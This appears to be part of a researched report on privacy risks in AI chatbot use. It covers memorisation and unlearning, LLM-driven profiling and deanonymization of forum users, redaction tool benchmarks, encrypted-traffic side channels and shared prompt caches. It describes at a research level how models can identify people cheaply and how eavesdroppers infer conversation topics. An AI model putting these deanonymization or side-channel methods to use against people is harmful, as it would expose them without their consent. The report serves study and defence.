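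In the recent hospital study, differential privacy lowered performance much more on some tasks than on others. With ε = 6, which permits a factor of about 400, accuracy at classifying financial documents fell from 87% to 75%, and the score for extracting information from pathology reports fell from 0.86 to 0.55. On the discharge summaries, where there was more data, the model lost only about two points out of 100. In repeated runs, differential privacy reduced the number of correct names on the first-letter test by about 40%. It gave no such reduction for the largest of the three models, but training that model to prefer text with the names masked cut the number of correct names from 48 to 3.

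Liu and colleagues object that differential privacy limits how much one record adds to the chance that a model produces a text, but does not directly limit extraction, because that chance may already be high. For instance, a model will complete a well-known quotation even if the developer removes one copy from the training data. The objection is sound when the concern is copyright or standard wording, but it has little force for a random password, which a model has practically no chance of producing unless it trained on it. They also found that a model can resist tests of whether a text was in its training data and still repeat the text. This finding matters more than the objection to auditors who use such tests instead of attempting extraction.

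### Filtering and deduplication

Filtering removes personal details before training. It works best on details with a fixed format, such as card numbers. Carlini, Liu and colleagues warn that no list of formats covers every secret, because people make typos and invent their own formats. When they tried to detect secrets automatically by comparing two models trained on different halves of the data, they missed some. Filtering also missed the passport number left in WildChat.

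Deduplication removes repeated text, which should help because repetition encourages memorisation, but the results are mixed. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found some memorisation even of text that appeared only a few times, and concluded that deduplication would not prevent every leak. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of the open model Pythia and found that the one trained on deduplicated data produced slightly more memorised text, 0.60% of its output compared with 0.55%. Liu and colleagues suggest that careless deduplication may even make extraction easier, because it makes the remaining texts more distinctive, and distinctive texts were among the easiest to extract in their experiments. They inferred this from the characteristics of the extracted texts, and a direct test would require training the same model with and without the duplicates.

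The obvious duplicates in a chat provider's data are overlapping copies of the same conversation. Removing them loses almost no information, but deduplication doesn't protect a secret that a user types only once.

### Why deleting a chat does not remove it from a model

A provider can delete a stored chat by erasing a file, but it cannot do the same to a model already trained on that chat. Training on the chat slightly changes a very large number of weights, which millions of other texts have also changed, so no single part of the model contains the chat. The sure way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it, which would be too expensive to do for one person's request.

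Researchers are developing a cheaper alternative called unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it stops producing particular text. Szep and colleagues applied one such method to a model fine-tuned on the financial documents, training it to suppress some of the names and testing it on others. The number of correct names fell from 3,601 to 2,717, and the model's accuracy at its task fell from 87% to 76%. The model had produced 3,402 names before it saw any of the documents, so many of the names the method suppressed were probably not memorised from them. The method had less effect on the discharge summaries.

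Unlearning also creates a privacy problem, because the provider needs the text to train the model to suppress it. If a user has deleted a chat, either the user would have to supply the secret again or the provider would have to keep a copy. In the GPT-4o experiment, further training brought back book passages that the chatbot had seemed unable to produce, which suggests caution about any method that trains a model to withhold text. A model that no longer produces a text after unlearning may still retain it.

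None of this affects the stored copies, and deleting a chat before the provider selects it for training prevents the problem entirely.

### Whether users' chats have resurfaced

There is no publicly known case of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini revealing a secret to a stranger because the model had memorised it from another user's chat. The closest incidents, such as the 2023 fault that showed ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' chats, either had a different cause or have no established cause.

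The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because outsiders have few ways to find one. They don't have the chats, so they cannot compare them with the model's output. The owner of a leaked detail could recognise it, but is unlikely to be the one asking the model.

An ordinary test can also miss memorised text that a cleverer one finds. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 passages that they had already extracted from ChatGPT's model and prompted the same model with the beginning of each. It completed only 3.5% of them, while a sister model without the conversational training completed 75%. An auditor who tested only the chat version this way would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

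Users could plant a made-up code in their own chats, leave training switched on, and ask a later model about it. A positive result would be striking, but little could be concluded from a negative one, because the provider might not have selected the chat, a filter might have removed the code, or the model might have learned it too weakly to produce it on request. Exposure scores could detect weak learning, but calculating them requires the probabilities that the model gives to many possible codes. According to Liu and colleagues, Anthropic's API and OpenAI's API for GPT-5 return no probabilities, and Google's Gemini returns only the top 20 at each step.

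Providers face none of these obstacles. They could plant canaries among the chats they select, train as usual and publish the exposure scores, much as Google's researchers did with Smart Compose. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that Google's report on its PaLM 2 model included a test with planted canaries, but that test measured memorization from the model's training in general, not from people's chats. Their own experiments at OpenAI used open models and invented records, so ChatGPT's users have no published measurement of how much of their conversations a new model memorizes.

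## Experiments on identifying people from what they write

Anyone who reads a text, such as a reviewer, a thief or an opposing lawyer, may be able to work out who wrote it without seeing a name, because each detail rules out some possible authors. This can happen even if no model has memorised the text.

Suppose a chat reveals four facts about its writer, including that she lives in a town of 60,000 people. The numbers are illustrative.

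| What the text reveals | Share of the remaining people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| She lives in the town | — | 60,000 |
| She is a woman | 1 in 2 | 30,000 |
| She is aged 45 to 49 | 1 in 15 | 2,000 |
| She is a vet | 1 in 2,000 | 1 |

Singling out one person among 60,000 takes about 15.9 bits of information (log₂ of 60,000). The woman's sex supplies 1 bit, her age band 3.9 and her job 11, the most because it is the rarest of the three facts. If she were a teacher instead, and one in 20 women her age were teachers, about 100 candidates would remain.

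### Guessing traits from Reddit comments

A language model can often infer such facts even when the writer does not state them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models that are now several generations old. One commenter mentioned waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They read the comments and recorded what they could tell about each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They could also see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine. They then gave nine models only the comments.

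GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). The human labelling took about 112 hours. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much and took 1/240 of the time.

These percentages cover only the 1,066 attributes that a human reader could already infer with reasonable confidence, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible (eight for each of 520 people). The users never confirmed the labels. The result is good evidence that profiling had become cheap, but it does not show that GPT-4 could discover 85% of the facts about a stranger.

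### Guessing traits from chatbot histories

Zaman and Garimella ran a similar test on ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people. They removed messages in which donors stated their age, sex, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 to guess three traits from the remaining messages. The results are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, which combine how often the model's guesses were right with how many members of each group it found.

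| Trait | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country (of four) | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Sex | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age band (of four) | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model settled on the right sex or country, it typically needed only the first 5% of the history. The score for country is less impressive than it looks because the filter did not target statements about where people lived, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names. A question about buses in Lagos might have stayed in the history. A person's language can also hint at their country; Brazilians, for example, often write in Portuguese.

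The model's errors followed stereotypes. It often guessed that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It recognised only half of the women as women and about half of the Pakistanis as Pakistani, and it put none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over in the right age band. A wrong guess makes someone harder to find, but an advertiser could still act on it.

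More personal conversations reveal more about the user. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, a model inferred about nine personal attributes from each of 240 invented conversations, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Results may differ for real conversations, because a model writing as a fictional patient may mention personal traits more or less often than a person would.

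### From traits to names

A list of traits still has to be matched to a person, which used to take an investigator hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated the matching in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They tested 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own pages on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and account handles. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

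The researchers also tried the agent on conversations with an AI. Anthropic had published 125 interviews that its software conducted with scientists about their work, with some details removed. The agent examined the 33 in which scientists discussed past research and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine to be right, but had no confirmed identities to check against. Scientists are also easier to find than most people because they publish papers about the projects they describe.

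For larger tests, the researchers built a system with four steps. A model extracts revealing details from each account, and software searches for the accounts with the most similar details. Another model compares the closest candidates and picks one or none. The system reports the match only if its confidence score passes a threshold. The table shows how many matches the system found when the researchers set that threshold so that 99% of reported matches were right. The older method is adapted from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

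| Task | Accounts searched | Matches found | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Hacker News account of a person on LinkedIn | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in a general film forum to their posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier posts to their later ones | 10,000 | About a third | About 0% |

Success depended heavily on how much people had written. In the film test, with a looser threshold of 90%, the system identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

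In these tests every person had a match to find. A real attacker may be looking for someone who is not on the list, and then every match is false. Lermen and colleagues express the share of reported matches that are right as:

precision = p·t ÷ (p·t + p·w + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of people who are on the list. The attacker matches a share t of those people to the correct account and a share w to the wrong one. The attacker also matches a share f of the people who are not on the list to somebody. Suppose t is 50% and both w and f are 1%. If everyone is on the list, 98% of the reported matches are right. If only one person in 100 is on the list, 33% are right.

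Lermen and colleagues estimate that when only one in 10,000 of the people a cautious attacker searches for is on the list, the attacker could find about 9% of those who are, with 90% of the reported matches correct. This is their least reliable result because it requires a false match for no more than about one in a million people who aren't on the list, and they tested only 5,000 such people, too few to measure so low a rate. They also acknowledge that people who openly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide.

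### Three ways to redact

Redaction tools use three main methods, often in combination. Pattern matching looks for text with a fixed format, such as a US Social Security number, which has groups of three, two and four digits. It is fast and runs on any computer, but it misses numbers spelled out in words.

Name recognition uses a small model trained to label words as people, places, organisations and so on. It can find a doctor's name that isn't on any list, but it may leave "the only heart surgeon in the county" untouched because the phrase contains no name.

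A large language model can also rewrite the phrase, for example as "a surgeon", but this takes much more computing power. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the user has to send the original text to that provider, so a tool meant to keep text private needs a model that runs on the user's own device.

### Measuring the risk that remains

Developers usually test these tools by counting how many identifiers they remove. This treats all details as equally important, but a date of birth narrows down who a person could be far more than their sex does. Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and ZIP code together are enough to identify 87% of Americans.

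Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, instead measure the chance of finding the person. They took 100 anonymous records from an American census survey, choosing people who could almost certainly be identified from five details, such as state, job and date of birth. They gave each an invented direct identifier, such as a name or phone number. GPT-4.1 then turned each profile into a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting. Some versions stated the details in standard form, others disguised them with unusual spelling or formatting, and others only implied them and left out the direct identifier.

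GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details that a tool had redacted from the text. If it recovered a direct identifier, the researchers counted the person as re-identified. Otherwise, they used the details it had guessed correctly to calculate the chance of picking out the right person in the American population, and counted the person as re-identified if that chance was above one in five.

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Implied only |
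|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft's Azure service (name recognition) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Microsoft's Presidio (patterns and name recognition) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the same prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |

Azure did best on stated details partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. GPT-4.1 was more precise. No tool helped much with implied details. Because the researchers chose people who were unusually easy to identify, the percentages are better for comparing tools than for estimating an ordinary writer's risk.

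Krčo and colleagues also tested a method in which one model guesses the writer's traits and another rewrites the text to defeat the guesses, over several rounds. When the researchers gave it the exact kinds of detail to protect, the rate of re-identification based on stated details fell to 2%. When they used Presidio's general list instead, the rate was 56%. People rarely know in advance which details will identify them, so 56% is probably closer to the rate in real use.

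### Failures in other languages

Presidio's failure rate on details in standard form rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while Azure and GPT-4.1 each did about as well in all three languages. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to Malaysia, using artificial records modelled on the country's 2000 census and adding local identifiers, including national identity numbers, pension fund numbers and tax numbers. The table averages the results for standard and unusual forms. "Wording kept" measures overlap with the original text, where 1 means no change.

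| Tool | Malaysian English: re-identified | Wording kept | Bahasa Malaysia: re-identified | Wording kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 96% | 1.00 | 98% | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with Anthropic's prompt | 23% | 0.94 | 29% | 0.92 |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 39% | 0.94 | 63% | 0.94 |
| Presidio | 45% | 0.82 | 40% | 0.17 |

Presidio's results in Bahasa Malaysia, the national language, show why privacy scores alone can mislead. Presidio destroyed most of the text but still left four in ten people identifiable. In one example, it deleted long stretches of harmless conversation but kept the pension fund number. OpenAI's tool kept the text readable, but its failure rate in Malaysian English rose from 18% to 59% on unusual forms.

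Claude's lead may be somewhat inflated, because Chew and colleagues also used a Claude model to write the conversations and to attack them, and models from one company may miss the same clues. The broader finding that language models adapt better than older tools to local formats matches the American results.

### What redaction costs

Removing details can also make the answer worse. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) gave five models eleven standard tests, with and without redaction. Their tool replaced each name or other detail with a numbered placeholder (London was always "location 1") and restored the originals before the answer was marked.

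After redaction, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 88% to 83% on a medical exam and from 80% to 32% on a test that requires finding facts in supplied documents. Some of the losses came from clumsy redaction, such as replacing "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses and removing both prices from a question about whether the euro had risen.

Numbered placeholders worked much better than replacing every detail with the same "redacted" marker, which makes it hard to tell characters apart. On a test of reasoning about long stories, GPT-4o mini scored 73% with the original text, 70% with placeholders and 52% with the marker. Telling the model that the text was redacted did not help. Someone asking about a dispute between three colleagues should therefore call them A, B and C rather than delete their names.

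Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, studied how much personal detail people could leave out of a prompt without getting a worse answer. They started with the most heavily redacted version of each prompt and restored details until a judge model accepted the answer. With GPT-5, 85.7% of the personal details in real open-ended prompts could be removed, and another 8.6% could be replaced with vaguer wording. With the smallest model they tested, only 19.3% could be removed.

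Deußer and colleagues found that stronger models lost more from redaction, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because Deußer and colleagues removed every detail their tool detected, including the ones the question was about, while Zhou and colleagues kept whatever the answer needed. Zhou and colleagues' search cannot itself protect anyone, because it evaluates each answer against the answer to the full prompt, so the model must receive that prompt. When models had to decide in advance what to remove, they tended to make details vaguer when they could have deleted them.

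Tests of particular tools had conflicting results on how much redaction reduces usefulness. *Redakto* (2026) reports that legal and medical texts were about as useful after its tool redacted them. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), judge models preferred the answer to the original prompt 75–80% of the time. That paper calls the loss modest, but the preference rate doesn't show how much better those answers were. The paper also tested very small models, which Zhou and colleagues found least able to handle missing details.

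### Tools that ask before sending

*Rescriber* (2024) describes a browser extension that highlights personal details in a message to a chatbot and lets the user choose whether to delete them or make them more general. The extension can use a small model on the user's own computer, so it can check the text without sending it elsewhere.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested a similar warning on ten computer science students. The students summarised documents and drafted emails in an imitation of ChatGPT, without knowing that the study was about privacy. When they pressed send, a panel listed names, addresses and similar details, and offered to replace each with a label, a fake substitute or a more general version.

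The students concentrated on the task and paid little attention to privacy until they had the panel. They then protected more details, sometimes by editing them by hand. The panel always came in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change, and ten students are too few to show how often the public would use it. The warning also deliberately ignored health and financial details, and a tool that flags only names could make people think the rest is safe.

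### What the provider already knows

The provider usually has the account holder's email address, and often a name and payment details. A patient who deletes her name from a hospital letter before pasting it into her own account therefore hides little from the provider. The account also links her conversations, so the provider can combine details she mentions months apart, and persistent memory may already hold her diagnosis.

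Redaction is more useful against people who receive the text without the account details, such as outside reviewers, lawyers given de-identified logs, and thieves who copy requests from a router. It also helps when an app sends the text through an API, because the model provider may know only who developed the app.

The objection is much weaker for other people named in the text, such as a lawyer's client or a doctor's patient. The provider may never have heard of them, so it can learn something new from a name in a prompt. These people typically don't know the text was sent, cannot delete it, and bear much of the risk of a request that benefits the sender.

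A provider that knows who an account holder is can more easily identify the people they write about. Suppose a doctor describes an unnamed patient, a woman aged 45 to 49 whose job is held by one in 200 women her age. In a town of 60,000 people, ten women would fit that description. If the provider knows that the doctor's practice has 6,000 patients, with the same mix of ages and sexes as the town, only one of them would fit.

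Replacing names does not end a professional's legal duties either. Krčo and colleagues point out that European law still covers text stripped only of direct identifiers, so it still applies to a hospital letter in which the patient's name has been changed to "Patient A".

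## Experiments on encrypted traffic and shared servers

An eavesdropper can learn something about a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of its encrypted packets. On a shared server, the speed of a reply can also depend on what another customer has just sent. Researchers call these indirect sources of information side channels.

### How word lengths show through encryption

Most chatbots send each token, or each small group of tokens, as soon as the model produces it, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer. TLS adds a roughly constant amount to the size of whatever it encrypts. If each packet carries one token, someone watching the network can subtract that amount to get the number of characters in the token. The words "you have an itchy rash" would appear as the lengths 3, 5, 3, 6 and 5, because a token usually includes the space before the word.

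The same sequence of lengths can fit many sentences. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) give the example "She has a ____ and a ____", which has nearly 800,000 grammatical solutions if the first noun has four letters and the second has five. They trained a language model to turn lengths back into text, taught it the chatbot's habitual phrases, and gave it each sentence it guessed as context for the next. The model accurately reconstructed 29% of a chatbot's answers and inferred the topic of 55%. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and several smaller services were vulnerable at the time, but Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, was not.

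Timing can also reveal information. Some servers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, so predictable passages arrive in bursts. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes an experiment that used these bursts to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was between 78% and 100%, depending on the decoding method, and fell as low as 24% when the model's answers were more random. Guessing would have been right 2% of the time. Picking one of 50 known prompts is much easier than working out a question nobody has seen.

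### Whisper Leak

A provider can obscure the lengths of individual words by sending several tokens in each packet. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the overall pattern of packet sizes and timings would still reveal the topic. Their assumed attacker only watches the traffic, and could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café wifi.

The two Microsoft researchers chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal. They had a language model write 100 ways of asking about it and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic and tested it on 20 of the 100 phrasings, which they had left out of the training.

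The researchers scored the software by how well it caught the target conversations without raising false alarms. A perfect detector would score 100%, and guessing about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, including models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, the best detector scored above 97%. It scored 91% for Claude 3 Haiku, 82–84% for Google's Gemini models and 71–78% for Amazon's Nova models. Two of the Gemini models sent about 55 tokens at a time, which probably protected them. But the Nova models sent only one or two at a time and were even harder to detect, so grouping tokens cannot fully explain the differences. All of these models are now old, and the researchers collected the data before any provider had responded to their findings.

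### Why most alarms about a rare topic are wrong

Almost half of the conversations that the researchers collected for each model were about money laundering, whereas on a real network almost none would be. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic, a million conversations would include 100 on that topic. A detector that catches half of those and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of the others would flag 50 conversations correctly and about 100 incorrectly, so only about a third of its alarms would be right.

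The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.043% | 427 | 10.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 83% |

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a similar ratio, with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. They reported that for 17 models, a detector set to catch only 5–20% of the target conversations would raise no false alarms. For eight of those models, it could catch half, still without false alarms.

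These projections are less reliable than they appear because the test was too small to measure such low false alarm rates. The published figures fit a test with about 2,300 background conversations. A detector that raised no false alarms among them got a projection of 100%. One false alarm meant a rate of 0.043%, which lowered the projection to 10.5% for a detector that caught half its targets. Four of the models have that projection. If such a detector had a true false alarm rate of 0.01%, it would raise no false alarms in a test of that size about four times in five, yet two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong in practice.

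The paper recommends a conservative reading, and Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that the figures are projections. But the announcement then claims that a government agency "could reliably identify" people asking about a sensitive topic, which the experiment does not show for a single conversation.

An observer who can follow the same person for weeks can identify who is interested in a topic much more accurately. Suppose one person in 400 is interested and raises the topic in 4 of every 100 conversations, and nobody else ever does, so the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. The observer uses the same detector but flags a person only after two alarms. Within 100 conversations, 69% of interested people and 0.005% of everyone else would reach two alarms. Among 400,000 people, the observer would flag about 690 of the 1,000 who are interested and about 20 of the rest,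 so 97% of the people flagged would be interested in the topic.

This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. In practice, a bank employee who often asks about payment rules might set off the detector repeatedly, and the observer would become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) measured the effect of repetition for a different signal, the bill. Some services send harder questions to a stronger model, and the bill shows how many went there. Using WildChat conversations, the study tried to distinguish users who asked medical questions in at least a fifth of their requests from users who never did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the bill from one service gave a score of 0.68 after five requests and 0.74 after fifty. For another service, the score hardly changed after the first twenty requests.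 Repetition therefore helps an attacker much less when each observation is weak.

### Padding and other defences

Cloudflare responded to Weiss and colleagues' attack by adding text of random length to each packet, a defence known as padding. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft Azure in October. OpenAI, Mistral and Azure chose padding. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

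McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because it had resisted protection more than other models:

| Defence | Detector's score without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Padding each piece of the answer | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Fake packets do not slow the answer, but they double or triple the traffic. For most other models, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk in simulations.

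Microsoft says that Azure's padding weakens the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. This may be right, since a small loss of accuracy can make a detector useless for finding a rare topic. But the paper doesn't report how many alarms would be correct after padding, and Microsoft is evaluating its own fix. The attack also improved as the researchers collected more training data, up to 121,111 conversations with one model, and a government could collect far more.

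Padding by the model's provider may also fail to protect people who use another company's chatbot. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini protected their own chat websites well, so that an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. But when another company builds a chatbot on a provider's API, its server unpacks the protected answer and typically sends it on to the user token by token. A patient who uses an app that explains medical letters may therefore be easier to eavesdrop on than one who uses ChatGPT directly.

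The researchers trained software to identify a conversation's topic from a list of ten medical or ten legal topics. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Service | Medical topic identified | Legal topic identified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's API | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's API | 73% | 81% |
| A chatbot built on GPT-4o | 92% | 89% |

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct whole conversations, and report recovering about 70% of the information on average. The figure is high largely because the medical questions in their test data all followed a similar pattern. The closest questions in the attackers' own collection had a word overlap of 0.85 with the victim's question, where 1 is identical, and the full attack raised this to 0.88 at best. On legal clauses, which varied more, the overlap rose from 0.47 to about 0.59. An eavesdropper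 would probably learn the subject of a conversation and some likely phrases, but would not get a reliable transcript.

### How far the laboratory is from a real network

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, published 60,000 recorded interactions so that researchers could compare attacks under the same conditions. They sent 60 prompts, 100 times each, to ten open models on their own server. Their software used only the encrypted replies to sort new prompts into six categories, such as coding and summarising, and was right 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives 76.7%.) They also watched the traffic of teams of AI agents and correctly identified the task, out of ten possible ones, about 85% of the time.

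These conditions favour the attacker. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can tell where each interaction starts and ends, and that every prompt fits one of the six categories. They also recorded the packets before travelling a long way across the internet could disturb their timing. On a home connection, the chatbot's traffic competes with video calls and downloads.

McDonald and Bar Or's topic was also unusually narrow. Most of their 100 phrasings ask whether money laundering is illegal, and a model probably gives much the same answer each time. A detector for political protest or depression would have to recognise thousands of different conversations, many of them with follow-up questions. Methods for identifying websites from encrypted traffic have had the same problem, doing well in the laboratory but worse on actual traffic.

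No one is publicly known to have used these attacks on real users. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because an observer who just records packets leaves no trace for the user or the provider to find.

Microsoft advises people to avoid highly sensitive topics on networks they don't trust, to choose providers that have added protections, and to use a VPN, which sends all of a device's traffic through another company's servers in an encrypted tunnel. A VPN makes it harder for whoever runs a café's wifi to monitor the traffic, but the VPN company can then watch it instead. Developers can avoid most of the problem by sending the whole answer at once, though users then have to wait for it.

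### Prompt caching

Providers can also leak information through prompt caching, the reuse of stored intermediate results from an earlier prompt. The results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts open with the same text, the server can reuse the results for that part. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured the wait for the first token of a reply to a cached prompt at about 22% of the usual time.

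If customers share a cache, an unexpectedly fast reply shows one customer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. It doesn't show who sent the prompt, and the customer has to know the opening already, so this is useless for most private messages. But someone with a leaked copy of a confidential contract could check whether anyone was putting it through a particular AI service, and a company could check whether a rival was using a set of instructions it had copied.

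The match has to be exact from the first word, and services typically cache only prompts above a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens. A short question about a symptom is therefore safe from this attack, while a long document pasted at the start of a prompt may not be.

### Which providers shared their caches

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers. One of their accounts sent a long string of random letters, and another then sent a string with the same first 95%. The researchers repeated this 250 times and compared the response times with those for new strings. Because the letters were random, only a shared cache could explain a consistently faster reply.

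| Result | Providers |
|---|---|
| Cache shared between all customers | Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity, Replicate |
| Cache shared only within a customer's organisation | Anthropic; OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
| No caching detected from response times | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together |

At OpenAI and Azure, the fully shared cache belonged to a model that converts text into numbers for search, not to a chat model. The providers in the last row may still have had caches. DeepSeek had one that it kept separate for each user, but it made no measurable difference to response times.

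Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their caching. OpenAI fixed its search model.

The researchers could not read other people's prompts this way. To extend a known opening word by word, an attacker would have to detect the tiny speed-up from one extra token, and every attempt adds the attacker's own guess to the cache. Addagada cites three attacks that did reconstruct prompts, with success rates of up to 100%, but against unprotected servers running the open-source systems vLLM and SGLang. Gu and colleagues point out that one of these attacks, run locally with no network delay, needed over 200 measurements for each recovered token and a cache that could be cleared on request. *Characterizing Contention-Induced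 Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines the failure of the timing signal when many requests compete for the same machine.

### Routers that undo the separation

A provider that keeps its customers' caches separate can't do so for people who reach it through a shared account. A router such as OpenRouter normally sends everyone's prompts to the provider under its own account, so the provider treats thousands of strangers as one customer.

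In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested this with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. None of the three shared caches between his accounts when he used them directly. Through OpenRouter, Groq served all matching prompts from a cache that another account had filled. OpenAI did so for 4.8% of them, and response times showed sharing at Fireworks. The sharing disappeared when each account used its own provider key, which OpenRouter allows. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company asked to see his code but did not respond after he gave it access.

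The problem was still there the following summer. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined 28 of the most used commercial models on OpenRouter and found that one account could detect another's cached text for 12 of them, which carried about a third of the traffic to the models in the sample. They found no sharing for one model and got no clear result for the other 15. They didn't need to time responses, because many APIs report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache, and that count, unlike response time, doesn't get noisier when a server is busy.

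The exact count also makes it easier for an attacker to read text they don't already have. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues used 258 requests to recover eight consecutive words that they had planted from another account. They chose among only four possible words at each position. With 2,048 possibilities, the same method would take about 98,000 requests, which a provider should notice. All the victims in the study were the researchers' own accounts, and nobody has publicly reported a real attack of this kind.

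### Keeping caches apart

Giving each customer a separate cache solves the problem but loses some of the savings. Many prompts from coding assistants open with the same thousands of words of public instructions, which a shared cache processes only once. Sun and colleagues estimate that full separation would cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much. Sharing only the public instructions, and caching everything after them separately for each customer, would add about 2%. Addagada, who simulated a similar design, estimates that it would keep 93% of the benefit of caching.

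Routers can't easily keep their customers' text separate on their own. The providers that Sun and colleagues examined offer no guaranteed way to label text by a router's customer, and Anthropic allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces, far fewer than a large router would need. The researchers got some separation by attaching a label derived from each customer's identity, but the provider uses that label only to help decide where to send the request and doesn't guarantee that it will keep customers separate.

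Other designs hide the speed difference instead. *Mirage* (2026) slows down replies only when a series of requests looks like probing. It has to delay the whole answer, because if it held back only the first word while the model kept writing, the next words would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. Slowing replies doesn't help if the API also reports how much of the prompt was cached, so a provider would have to hide that count as well.

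## Services designed so that the operator cannot read the text

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise that customers have few ways to check. Some services try to replace it with a technical barrier, either by keeping the private text on the user's machine or by sending it to the operator's computers in a form that the operator's staff should be unable to read.

### A model on the user's own machine

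Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without a provider. The patient could paste her hospital letter into a downloaded model with her wifi switched off.

Memory is the main constraint, because the computer has to hold all the weights at once:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish model weights at 16 bits each. People who run models at home usually round the weights to about 4 bits, which makes the answers slightly worse.

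| Model size | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 20 billion, such as GPT-OSS-20B | 40 GB | 10 GB | A laptop with 16 GB |
| 70 billion, such as Llama 3.3 | 140 GB | 35 GB | A workstation or an expensive laptop |
| 1 trillion, among the largest open models | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with several graphics processors |

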